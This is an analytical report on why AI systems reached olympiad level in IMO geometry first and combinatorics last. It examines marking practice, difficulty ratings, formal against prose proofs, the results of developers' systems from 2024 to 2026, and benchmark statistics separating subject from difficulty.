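# Uneven AI progress in olympiad geometry, algebra, number theory and combinatorics

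## The four olympiad subjects and the two kinds of AI system

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition in which school pupils write mathematical proofs under exam conditions. AI developers use its problems to test mathematical reasoning. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and AI systems reached olympiad level in geometry first and combinatorics last. Any explanation of that order depends on what the problems in each subject require, how examiners mark the answers, and what a developer has shown when it announces that an AI system solved a problem.

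### The competition and its marking

Seven countries took part in the first IMO, in Romania in 1959. According to the IMO, more than 110 now take part, each with a team of up to six contestants who are under 20 and not yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) allow only writing and drawing instruments, which rules out books, calculators and computers.

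Each of the six problems is scored from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. About half of the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The medal boundaries therefore depend on how everyone else did, and "gold-medal level" is not a fixed standard. Gold required 35 points in 2025, as the Czech team leader Josef Tkadlec reported for Matematická olympiáda, the Czech national olympiad. In 2026 it required 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

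The IMO awards points mainly for proofs. Five of the six 2025 problems require the contestant to determine something, such as a smallest constant or a set of possible values (IMO, 2025). A contestant who gives the right value without a proof gets at most 1 of the 7 points, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks progress in AI.

The difficulty of each position is a matter of design. Countries send in proposals (235 of them in 2025), a committee that the host appoints cuts these to a shortlist of about 30, and the team leaders, who together form the jury, pick the final six. The jury aims for an order of difficulty that runs 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Each day has one easy, one medium and one hard problem, so problems 1 and 4 open the two days gently, and problems 3 and 6 close them. (The British leader's account in IMO Register's *IMO 2016 UK Team Leader’s report* (2016) calls "easy",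 "medium" and "hard" inaccurate names, since by the standards of ordinary schooling even the easy one is very hard.)

Results mostly match the difficulty the jury intended. All six British contestants in 2026 had full marks on problems 1 and 4, and only one of them solved problem 3 or problem 6. But the jury has only a few days with the shortlist and sometimes misjudges a problem's difficulty. Evan Chen, who trains olympiad students and has marked at the IMO, wrote a complete solution to problem 3 of 2025 in about an hour. In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), he recalls knowing then that the problem was far easier than the jury expected. Problem 6 that year was harder than the jury expected, and Tkadlec counted 6 solvers among 630 contestants.

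The IMO calls its marking process coordination. For each problem, the jury approves a marking scheme that sets how many points each kind of partial progress earns. Each team's leader and deputy leader read their own students' scripts, the host's coordinators read them independently, and then the two sides meet to agree on a mark. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the person in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury.

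Marking schemes differ a lot in how easily they award partial marks. A committee member who helped write the scheme for problem 3 of 2023 recalls in *Looking back on the Problem Selection Committee* (2023) that a contestant could easily get 5 points without solving the problem. Chen found that most scripts for problem 5 of 2024 earned 0, 1 or 7. Partial marks on different problems are therefore not really comparable, for machines or for people.

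### What each subject asks for

A **geometry** problem describes a figure and makes a claim about it. Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO starts from a triangle ABC, with M and N the midpoints of AB and AC, and two points K and L inside the triangle that satisfy three angle conditions. The contestant must prove that the centre of the circle through A, K and L is equally far from M and N. The solution in Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) begins by adding the point X where line BK meets AC and the point Y where line CL meets AB. Each angle condition then becomes a statement that four points lie on one circle. Points that a solver adds to make a proof possible are called auxiliary points.

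**Algebra** at the olympiad means mostly inequalities, sequences, polynomials and functional equations, in which the unknown is a whole function. Problem 5 of 2026 asks for every function f, from positive real numbers to positive real numbers, such that for all x and y

√((x² + f(y)²) / 2) ≥ (f(x) + y) / 2 ≥ √(x·f(y)).

The solutions are the functions f(x) = x + c with a constant c ≥ 0. (Chen's notes give c > 0, but c = 0 also works, because the line above then reduces to the standard inequalities between the quadratic, arithmetic and geometric means of x and y.) Checking these solutions takes one line, and most of the work is in proving that there are no others.

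**Number theory** is the study of whole numbers, including topics such as divisibility, primes and remainders. In problem 4 of 2025, each term of an infinite sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. A proper divisor of a number is any divisor except the number itself. The task is to find all possible first terms. The sequence can start with 6, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and every later term is also 6. If it starts with 12, the next term is 6 + 4 + 3 = 13, and the sequence can't continue because 13 is prime and has only one proper divisor.

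Olympiad **combinatorics** covers counting, arrangements, graphs (networks of points and links), games, tilings and step-by-step processes. In Problem 6 of 2025, a tiling problem, Matilda places non-overlapping rectangular tiles on a grid of 2025 × 2025 squares and must leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The task is to find the smallest number of tiles she needs. A full answer consists of a tiling that uses that number and a proof that no tiling uses fewer. The tiling is a witness, the mathematical term for an explicit object that shows a claimed construction exists.

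Combinatorics problems need little prior theory, and the organisers try to keep it that way. The 2023 selection committee rejected every shortlist candidate that relied on either of two named theorems about matchings in graphs, because it thought contestants who had never seen the theorem would be at an unfair disadvantage. Geometry has many more standard methods that trained contestants are expected to know.

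These labels are judgements. The shortlist is divided by subject, but the final papers give only the country that proposed each problem, and some problems straddle two subjects. Problem 3 of 2025 concerns functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a). Chen treats it as a functional equation, which would make it algebra, but the divisibility condition and the use of primes in the solution also suggest number theory. Problem 5 of that year is a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers. One must keep the running sum of all the numbers below a limit, and the other must do the same for the sum of their squares. Tkadlec calls it a game with inequalities, so it could be labelled combinatorics or algebra. The 2026 paper has a blackboard process built on greatest common divisors (problem 1) and a game in which a player cuts up a paper triangle to get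 a particular angle (problem 4). With six problems a year, relabelling one can noticeably change a tally by subject.

### How hard is a problem?

Comparing subjects fairly requires a measure of difficulty that is independent of the AI systems. The usual choice is the rating from the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), which Chen (2019) first offered to students in *MOHS hardness scale* as a guide to practice problems. The June 2025 edition, *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025), gives a subject letter and a rating to every IMO problem from 2000 to 2024. Ratings go up in steps of 5. A problem rated 5 is very easy by IMO standards, 25 is the middle of the scale, 40 is too hard for the medium slot, and only a handful of contestants solve a problem rated 45. Chen calls 50 "brutal" and reserves 55 and 60 for problems too long or tedious for a timed exam.

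The averages below come from his table, worked out position by position over the 25 years.

| Position | Average rating | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 8.6 | 5 | 20 |
| Problem 4 | 10.6 | 5 | 15 |
| Problem 2 | 23.4 | 5 | 45 |
| Problem 5 | 23.8 | 15 | 35 |
| Problem 3 | 37.4 | 25 | 45 |
| Problem 6 | 39.4 | 25 | 50 |

The average ratings rise in exactly the order the jury plans, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Chen knew each problem's position when he rated it and also consults the contestants' scores. The ranges are more informative. A problem 2 can be anything from trivial to nearly the hardest on the paper, so position alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

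Contestants' scores are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Chen rates problems 2 and 3 of 2017 both at 40, yet their average marks were 2.304 and 0.042. He thinks that problem 2 used up the contestants' time and had an unreasonably generous marking scheme, while problem 3 offered almost no partial credit. His own students often solved problem 3 when they were given it by itself.

Chen insists that the ratings are personal opinion. A forum user who rates problems on the same scale reports, in *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)*, ratings that average 4.5 points below Chen's on problems the user had solved and 6.7 points above on problems the user could not solve. A gap of 5 points between two problems therefore probably means very little, while a gap of 20 is hard to explain by personal taste. Chen later turned against the ratings, and in *MOHS was a mistake* (2024) he complains of endless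 heated arguments over them and advises experienced students to stop using them.

Two limits of these ratings matter more for AI. The table ends with 2024, so it has no ratings for the problems of 2025 and 2026. Chen also rates difficulty for a well-trained person who knows the standard techniques and has four and a half hours, and Epoch AI points out that people and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons.

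### Formal systems and reasoning models

Some AI systems write their proofs in a language that a machine can check. The most important one here is Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. Coq and Isabelle serve the same purpose. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as a = 2j and b = 2k, then justifies the step to a + b = 2(j + k) by a rule that the checker accepts. To avoid repeating such work, Lean users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can cite. Google's AlphaProof writes in Lean. Its companion AlphaGeometry2 writes in a language that Google devised for Euclidean geometry and that can express little else.

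When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. For practical purposes, no examiner needs to be able to read the argument. A proof that Lean rejects gets no partial credit.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the problem on the exam paper. Translating the problem from ordinary language into a formal statement is called formalization, or autoformalization when a model does it, and a mistake there can change the problem. For example, problem 3 of 2025 asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for all the functions in question. If the translation leaves out "smallest", any sufficiently large constant will do, and Lean will accept a proof of a much easier problem. *IMO Lean formalization conventions* warns of a high risk of mistakes in statements that nobody has tested by writing out a solution. Its author, who chaired the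 selection committee for the 2024 IMO, formalized the statements of all that year's shortlisted problems outside geometry but wrote formal solutions for only a handful. Proofs in a special geometry language have the same limitation, and their correctness also depends on the language's built-in rules being sound.

A reasoning model is a general language model trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. It works in ordinary prose and can read the exam paper as contestants do, which removes the risk of errors in translation. The two kinds of system differ more in their output than in their components. AlphaProof includes a language model, and a user can ask a reasoning model to write Lean.

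Prose proofs have to be marked by readers, who can make mistakes. A full mark means that the graders found no gap. This is good evidence when the graders are experts with a careful marking scheme, but it is not the guarantee that Lean gives. *MathArena* (2025), by Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, tests models on new competitions soon after they take place and is an example of careful marking. Competitions usually keep their marking schemes private, so the project's graders write their own, modelled on the real ones. Two judges independently mark each anonymised solution and give reasons for the mark. Balunovic and colleagues used human judges because they considered automated grading of proofs inadequate in 2025.

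Other evaluations use one model to grade another's work, which is far cheaper. However, *RIMO* (Chen, Qin and Shu, 2025) lists model judges, and reference solutions that may contain errors, among the sources of noise and possible bias in olympiad benchmarks. Scores also depend on how many attempts are counted. MathArena collects four answers to each problem and reports the average, so a model that writes one perfect proof and three that earn no points scores 1.75 out of 7. A developer who submitted only the perfect proof could report a 7.

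## What AI solved at the olympiads of 2024, 2025 and 2026, by subject

The 2024, 2025 and 2026 olympiads had 18 problems in total. Twelve were mainly algebra, geometry or number theory, and the leading AI systems solved all of them in the year they were set, if developers' reports for 2026 are right. The other six were mainly combinatorics. The leading systems solved neither of the two in 2024, one of the two in 2025 and, according to the same reports, both in 2026.

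| Problem | Subject and topic | AI systems with a full solution | Human team's average (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/1 | Algebra: sums of rounded-down multiples | AlphaProof | 5.7 |
| 2024/2 | Number theory: greatest common divisors | AlphaProof | 0.5 |
| 2024/3 | Combinatorics: a sequence that counts its own terms | None | 0.0 |
| 2024/4 | Geometry: angles in a triangle | AlphaGeometry2 | 3.7 |
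| 2024/5 | Combinatorics: a snail on a board with hidden monsters | None | 1.3 |
| 2024/6 | Algebra: a functional equation | AlphaProof | 0.0 |
| 2025/1 | Combinatorics, partly geometry: lines through grid points | Google, OpenAI, Harmonic | 6.5 |
| 2025/2 | Geometry: two circles and a tangent | Google, OpenAI, Harmonic, ByteDance | 5.5 |
| 2025/3 | Number theory or algebra: functions and divisibility | Google, OpenAI, Harmonic, ByteDance | 1.8 |
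| 2025/4 | Number theory: proper divisors | Google, OpenAI, Harmonic, ByteDance | 6.7 |
| 2025/5 | Algebra or combinatorics: a game with inequalities | Google, OpenAI, Harmonic, ByteDance | 2.0 |
| 2025/6 | Combinatorics: a tiling | None | 0.2 |
| 2026/1 | Number theory: a blackboard process | Huawei, Xiaohongshu (claimed) | 7.0 |
| 2026/2 | Geometry: midpoints and a circle's centre | Huawei, Xiaohongshu (claimed) | 3.2 |
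| 2026/3 | Combinatorics: a game of cutting a stick | Huawei, Xiaohongshu (claimed) | 1.3 |
| 2026/4 | Combinatorics, partly geometry: a game of cutting triangles | Huawei, Xiaohongshu (claimed) | 7.0 |
| 2026/5 | Algebra: a functional equation | Huawei, Xiaohongshu (claimed) | 6.8 |
| 2026/6 | Number theory: a sequence with common divisors | Huawei, Xiaohongshu (claimed) | 1.8 |

The human column shows the marks of one national team each year. The teams are the one that came 73rd in 2024, the one that came 38th in 2025, and the British team, which came equal 8th in 2026. The 2024 and 2025 marks are from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2024) and *Team Score Distribution* (2025). The teams differ a lot in strength, having earned 27%, 54% and 65% of the available marks, so the column is a rough guide to which problems were hard within a year but useless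 for comparing years. Contestants overall earned 38.2% of the marks in 2024 and 43.77% in 2025, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, or an average of about 16 and 18 points out of 42.

### 2024: four problems solved, both combinatorics problems missed

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two systems together scored 28 points, earning the full 7 points on each of four problems. AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, solved the two algebra problems and the number theory problem. AlphaGeometry2, a specialised geometry program, solved problem 4.

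Neither system solved problem 3 or problem 5. In problem 3, each term of a sequence, from some point on, is the number of times the previous term has already appeared. The contestant has to prove that either the terms in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle. In problem 5, a snail tries to cross a board with monsters hidden on some squares, and returns to the start whenever it meets one. The contestant has to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

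These two failures don't match how hard the problems were for people. AlphaProof solved problem 6, the hardest on the paper, which only five contestants solved, but it didn't solve problem 5, which was in the medium slot. On the 73rd-placed team, nobody scored on problem 6, but one member solved problem 5 and another got a point on it. Two problems are a small sample, but this is the best evidence from the three years that a leading system had a weakness in combinatorics itself.

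The two failures also left the systems one point short of a gold medal, with 28 points against a boundary of 29. A contestant with the same four solutions could have made up the difference with partial credit on problem 3 or 5, but AlphaProof had little chance of earning any because a failed Lean search produces no proof to mark.

The systems worked under very different conditions from the contestants. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over the others, whereas contestants have nine hours for the whole paper. AlphaGeometry2 solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. AlphaProof also generated variations of the problems and kept training on them during the contest.

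The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the IMO's rules. Lean had already checked every step of AlphaProof's proofs, so the main remaining risk was a mistake in translating the problems into Lean. The score is therefore good evidence of which problems the two systems could prove, but not of how they would have done in an exam room.

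Google DeepMind also tried a system that reasoned in ordinary language on the 2024 problems, but gave no score and said only that the results "showed great promise".

### 2025: five problems solved and the last one missed

In 2025 the leading systems mostly wrote their proofs in prose. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five problems, as Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* noted, and both missed problem 6, the tiling problem. Harmonic announced the same result for Aristotle, its system that produces machine-checked proofs. Five full solutions earn 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold that year.

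Human gold medallists often had the same marks as the AI systems. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists three British gold medallists, who all scored 7 on each of the first five problems and 0 on the sixth. A system that lost one point anywhere on problems 1 to 5 would have won silver, so the medal is little guide to how far these systems were above or below the best contestants. The marks by problem are more useful, and on problem 6 the AI systems failed along with nearly everyone else.

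Google's result has the strongest outside confirmation. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they use for students. The model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. It explored several approaches in parallel before answering. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints for IMO problems.

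The coordinators' approval covers only the answers. Luong and Lockhart add that the IMO's review did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model, so there is some doubt about what the developer put into the prompt. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* gives an example from problem 4, where the number 6 is central to the solution. The coordinator would count a "6" anywhere in a prompt for that problem as cheating. There is no evidence that any developer did this, but a reader could not detect it from the finished proof.

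OpenAI did not use the official marking. Instead, three former IMO medallists marked its proofs independently and agreed on the scores. Like Google, OpenAI published its proofs so other mathematicians could look for gaps. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that neither model had tools or internet access.

ByteDance reported 30 points for Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean. It earned full marks on problems 2 through 5, 2 points on problem 1, and none on problem 6. It completed a proof of problem 1 after the contest.

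Three of the four developers' systems fully solved problem 1 in 2025, which is at least partly a combinatorics problem because it asks how many lines of a certain kind can be used to cover a triangular array of points. It was also one of the two easiest problems for the 38th-placed human team, whose members averaged 6.5 points on it. The only problem that no leading system solved that year was a hard combinatorics problem. This is much weaker evidence that AI lags in combinatorics than the two failures of 2024. Seed-Prover's trouble with problem 1 does suggest a subject gap, since it solved problems 3 and 5, on which the same human team averaged 2 points or less, but this is only one system's result on one problem.

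Models that the public could use in July 2025 were much weaker than the systems behind that month's "gold-medal" results. Every public model that Balunovic and colleagues tested scored below 40% on the 2025 problems, or less than 17 points. The boundary for bronze was 19, and the average contestant earned about 18. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* gives 11.9% for xAI's Grok 4, or about 5 points. Epoch AI reports that choosing the best of four attempts helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top scorer, solve a problem that Epoch rates 25 on the MOHS scale, the middle of the range.

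In June 2026 LLM Stats' *IMO 2025* (2026) listed 35 points for MiniMax M3, an openly available model, the same total as the leading AI systems of 2025. MiniMax reported the score itself, and the site lists it as unverified. The problems and their solutions had also been public for almost a year, so the score deserves much less weight than one from the week of the contest.

### 2026: labelling the problems

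The 2026 subject labels in the table are based on the wording in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Problems* (2026) and on Chen's write-ups of the solutions. Problem 2 is clearly geometry, and problem 5 is clearly algebra.

Problem 1 fits better under number theory than combinatorics. It resembles a combinatorics problem because a player repeatedly changes numbers on a blackboard, but the changes use greatest common divisors, and Chen's proof follows how many times a fixed prime divides each number. He describes the process as a version of Euclid's algorithm for 2026 numbers.

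Problem 4 involves a triangle, but the table lists it under combinatorics. The solution needs little geometry beyond the sum of a triangle's angles. Mulan repeatedly cuts the triangle in two, trying to get an angle of θ, and her opponent throws away one piece each time. She can force a win exactly when θ is 180° divided by a whole number that is at least 2. For any other θ, the proof shows that her opponent can always keep a triangle in which no angle is a multiple of θ. Finding a property that one player can always preserve is a typical step in solving a combinatorial game.

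Problem 3, in which two players cut up a stick and then take turns claiming the pieces, is clearly combinatorics. Problem 6 concerns an infinite sequence in which each new term is the smallest number that is larger than the previous term and shares a factor with every earlier term. Contestants must prove that the sequence eventually grows in a repeating pattern. The condition on common factors makes it number theory, though it could reasonably be called combinatorics if the pattern is given more weight.

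By these labels the 2026 paper had one easy combinatorics problem and one hard one, as in 2025.

### Who claimed full marks in 2026

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, were the first to announce a perfect score of 42 out of 42. An AFP report in The Standard names the systems as Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score. The companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human intervention during the test and that the organisers graded its solutions.

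If that account is right, Xiaohongshu's score has the same kind of backing as Google's in 2025. However, the AFP report quotes the companies but no IMO official, and it does not specify who marked Huawei's solutions. Until the organisers confirm the two companies' scores, they are best treated as company claims that are quite likely to be true. A company has good reason not to make a false statement about the IMO's marking, because the IMO could easily contradict it.

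Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested four systems: one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Axiom Math, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He said on LinkedIn that all four got a perfect score of 42. His test was independent of the developers' own, but a LinkedIn post is weaker evidence than careful marking of each proof. Kimi K3 scored 35 in a different test the same year.

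### Where weaker models lost marks in 2026

Perfect scores cannot show which subject is hardest for a system, so weaker models are more informative. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) gives marks by problem for eight models, with totals from a perfect 42 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 16 for a small version of Qwen. Cline ran the models inside the coding tool it makes. The table below shows the total marks the eight models lost on each problem, out of 56, beside the median human mark that Cline gives.

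| 2026 problem | Subject | Marks lost by eight models (of 56) | Human median (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number theory | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 26 | 1 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 27 | 0 |
| 4 | Combinatorics, partly geometry | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | Number theory | 29 | 0 |

The models lost almost the same number of points on the geometry problem, the stick-cutting game and the hard number theory problem, so combinatorics does not stand out as a weakness in these results. Kimi K3 got full marks on the stick-cutting game but lost 3 points on the geometry problem and 4 on problem 6. Seven of the eight models also solved the easier combinatorics problem completely.

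Models and people struggled with the same three problems, but their results differed on the functional equation in problem 5, where the median contestant scored 2 points and seven of the eight models scored 7. Any unusual strength the models had in this test was in algebra.

The geometry result is a little surprising because a specialised program solved the 2024 geometry problem in seconds. Cline's models are general ones that wrote their proofs as text, and six of the eight got 4 points or fewer on problem 2. AI's early lead in geometry came from programs built for geometry, and general models did not automatically do as well.

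This test is worth following up, but it should not settle anything. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, and a third resolved disagreements. OpenAI and Anthropic also had other models in the test. Cline reran models after fixing faults in its software, then took each model's best mark on each problem across several attempts. A total can therefore combine answers from different runs, and it will usually be higher than a single run would give. Cline warns that small changes to prompts or retries can shift the scores. Each subject had only one or two problems, so a single unusual one could produce most of the pattern.

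## Whether the gap is about subject or only about difficulty

Three unsolved problems are little evidence that the gap is about subject. A sceptic can accept the whole record of 2024 and 2025 and still say that AI systems failed on these problems because they were hard, and that they just happened to be combinatorial. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI provides most of the support for this argument for 2025.

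### Burnham's argument about the 2025 paper

Burnham reports Chen's difficulty ratings for the 2025 paper, which are 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15 for problems 1 to 5 and 50 for problem 6. The paper is unusual because it has one very hard problem instead of the normal two hard ones. Since 2000, only one other paper has had five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated 50.

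No problem was rated between 25 and 50, the range where the limit of the 2025 systems probably lay. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30, from the American national olympiad, in May. Burnham concludes that the five solutions mostly showed better reliability, and that the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

The paper provides even less evidence about subjects. It had no problem rated around 50 from another subject and no combinatorics problem from the middle of the scale, so it can't separate the effect of subject from that of difficulty.

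Human marks support Burnham's description and show that problem 3 in 2025 was not as hard as its position implies. The British team earned 24 of 42 marks on that problem and none on problem 6, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 the team earned 8 marks on problem 3 and 6 on problem 6, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024).

But difficulty alone does not easily explain one of Burnham's own observations. No publicly available model solved problem 1 in MathArena's test, although its difficulty rating of 5 is the lowest on the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, which is rated 25.

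The triangular array in problem 1 has n points on each side. When n is at least 4, one of the covering lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves the same problem on a smaller triangle, so a contestant only has to work out the case n = 3. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence. Google's and OpenAI's systems also solved the problem, but they needed paragraphs of algebra for this step. Burnham blames a lack of spatial intuition. If he is right, the weakness would affect only the part of combinatorics that involves shapes.

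### What the count of unsolved problems is worth

Of the 12 problems in 2024 and 2025, 4 were mainly combinatorial. If the 3 unsolved problems were a random draw from the 12, the chance that all 3 would be combinatorial is about 1.8%, because only 4 of the 220 possible sets of 3 are entirely combinatorial.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because people noticed the pattern before they calculated how unlikely it was. Three failures in algebra would have prompted a report about algebra instead. A fairer calculation counts every way all three failures could fall in the same subject, which adds one way for algebra and one for number theory.

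The larger problem is that systems mostly fail on hard problems, so the failures aren't a random draw. Two of the unsolved problems were in hard positions (3 and 6) and one was in a medium position (2 or 5). Two of the four problems in hard positions were combinatorial, so the chance of picking exactly those two at random is 1/6. One of the four in medium positions was combinatorial, so the chance of picking it is 1/4. The chance of picking all three is therefore 1/24. The table also gives the results of moving problem 3 of 2025 to the medium group, where its rating puts it, and of counting the game in problem 5 of 2025 as combinatorics.

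| Assumption | Chance of the pattern |
|---|---|
| Any 3 of the 12 problems are equally likely to be unsolved | 4/220 = 1.8% |
| The same, but a cluster in any one subject counts | 6/220 = 2.7% |
| Two failures in hard positions and one in a medium position | 1/24 = 4.2% |
| The same, with 2025/3 treated as medium | 1/15 = 6.7% |
| The same, with 2025/5 also labelled combinatorics | 2/15 = 13% |

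None of these is a proper significance test. They pool AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 with the very different systems of 2025, and "hard" and "medium" are crude groups. But they show how quickly the 1.8% grows under reasonable assumptions. The evidence should make someone who already suspected a weakness in combinatorics a little more confident, but it gives others little reason to suspect one.

### The snail problem

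The best contest evidence against the sceptic is still that AlphaProof solved problem 6 of 2024, the functional equation, but not problem 5, the snail problem. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the statement of problem 6. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers for which, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

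AlphaProof solved the problem that asks for the largest number of different values f(r) + f(−r) can take as r varies, but it missed the snail problem. The British team earned 6 of 42 marks on the problem AlphaProof solved and 31 on the snail problem. The team that came 31st earned 0 and 22, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Together the two teams got 7% of the marks on the problem AlphaProof solved and 63% on the one it missed.

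Chen's ratings make the contrast much weaker. The functional equation, the hardest problem AlphaProof solved, is rated 40. Burnham also mentions a problem rated 35 that AlphaProof failed to solve. This must be the snail, because *MOHS hardness* lists the other problem it failed to solve, problem 3 of 2024, as an example of a 45. The 5-point gap between the snail and the functional equation is too small to mean much.

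Chen also rates problem 3 above problem 6, so by his scale AlphaProof missed the hardest problem on the paper, as we would expect if the gap were only about difficulty. Difficulty could also explain the failure on problem 6 of 2025, which has a higher rating than any problem an AI system had solved at an IMO. It doesn't easily explain the third failure, on the snail problem.

In 2025, Burnham tried the public version of Deep Think six times on the problem rated 35, and it was wrong every time. He thinks the problem needs something like creativity.

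### Do people score lower on combinatorics too?

If contestants also do worst in combinatorics, the same pattern in AI systems may need no special explanation. The table below pools six team results, two from each year from 2024 to 2026, and groups the 18 problems by the subject labels given earlier. Three of the results are Britain's, with the 2026 result taken from the British Mathematical Olympiad. The other three are from the teams that came 31st in 2024, 38th in 2025 and 4th in 2026, whose marks the International Mathematical Olympiad publishes. Each percentage is the share of available marks that the teams earned.

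| Subject | Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Problems 3 and 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 78% | No problems | 78% |
| Number theory | 84% | 37% | 65% |
| Algebra | 83% | 7% | 64% |
| Combinatorics | 85% | 11% | 48% |

People did worst in combinatorics, the last subject in which AI systems reached olympiad level, and best in geometry, the first. But the first column shows no sign of a human weakness in combinatorics. The low total comes from the hard positions. Over the three years, combinatorics filled three of those six positions and geometry filled none, so a contestant equally good at every subject would still have scored lower in combinatorics.

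Even within the hard positions, number theory's lead over combinatorics is partly due to problem 3 of 2025, which was relatively easy. These teams scored 27 of 84 marks on the hard number theory problem of 2026 and 18 on the stick-cutting game, a much smaller difference.

Six teams are a small sample, and most of them were well above average. Still, the figures show how reading a contest record by subject can mislead. A system that solved every easy and medium problem and failed on every hard one would have appeared weak in combinatorics but not in geometry.

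### A test with the difficulty mix held nearly fixed

Much better evidence comes from a larger set of problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-AnswerBench, which has 400 problems from national, regional and international olympiads, 100 in each subject. Each has a short answer, so a program can mark it. Experts sorted the problems into four levels of increasing difficulty: pre-IMO, IMO-easy (the standard of IMO problems 1 and 4), IMO-medium (2 and 5) and IMO-hard (3 and 6 or beyond).

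| Subject | Pre-IMO | IMO-easy | IMO-medium | IMO-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 11 | 46 | 32 | 11 |
| Geometry | 13 | 44 | 32 | 11 |
| Number theory | 2 | 20 | 31 | 47 |
| Combinatorics | 4 | 19 | 31 | 46 |

The number theory and combinatorics sets have almost the same mix of easier and harder problems, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a large difference between a model's scores on them. The next table shows seven of the 13 models that Luong and colleagues tested in August and September 2025. The last column is the number theory score minus the combinatorics score, in percentage points.

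| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory | Combinatorics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.4% | 23.3% | 26.6% | 20.0% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.9% | 74.8% | 71.2% | 46.4% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 74.3% | 77.1% | 48.0% | 29.1 |
| Grok 4 | 75.5% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (public version) | 78.0% | 83.0% | 77.0% | 49.0% | 28.0 |
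| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% | 9.0 |

All 13 models did better in number theory than in combinatorics, and for ten of them the gap was between 22 and 30 points. The other three were the two weakest models, which solved few problems in any subject, and the version of Deep Think that Google entered in the 2025 IMO.

GPT-5's gap is very unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of problems. If a model scores p and q on two sets of 100 problems, the standard error of the difference is at most about √(p(1 − p)/100 + q(1 − q)/100). For GPT-5 that comes to 6.7 points, and its gap is 3.7 times as large.

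The IMO gold version of Deep Think was run only once, so the standard error of its gap between number theory and combinatorics is √(0.78 × 0.22/100 + 0.69 × 0.31/100) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points. The gap of 9 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both subjects, a gap at least that large in either direction would turn up about 15% of the time. The 95% range runs from a 3-point lead for combinatorics to a 21-point lead for number theory, so we can't tell from this result whether the strongest model of 2025 still had a gap.

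The IMO version of Deep Think scored 20 points higher than the public version in combinatorics but only 1 point higher in number theory, which suggests that the weakness in combinatorics was largely fixable without a new kind of system. However, Luong and colleagues say the benchmark played a crucial role in developing the IMO version. Google may therefore have tuned the model for problems of this type, and the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

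### How far to trust the comparison

Marking errors are too rare to matter here. Luong and colleagues compared automatic and human marking on 800 answers and found that they differed on 9.

How the team altered the problems matters more. To stop models from reproducing memorised solutions, the team reworded problems, changed numbers and added distractions. In one combinatorics problem, they replaced a general n with a specific value and inserted a set of 50 random integers and a quadratic function, both irrelevant to the question.

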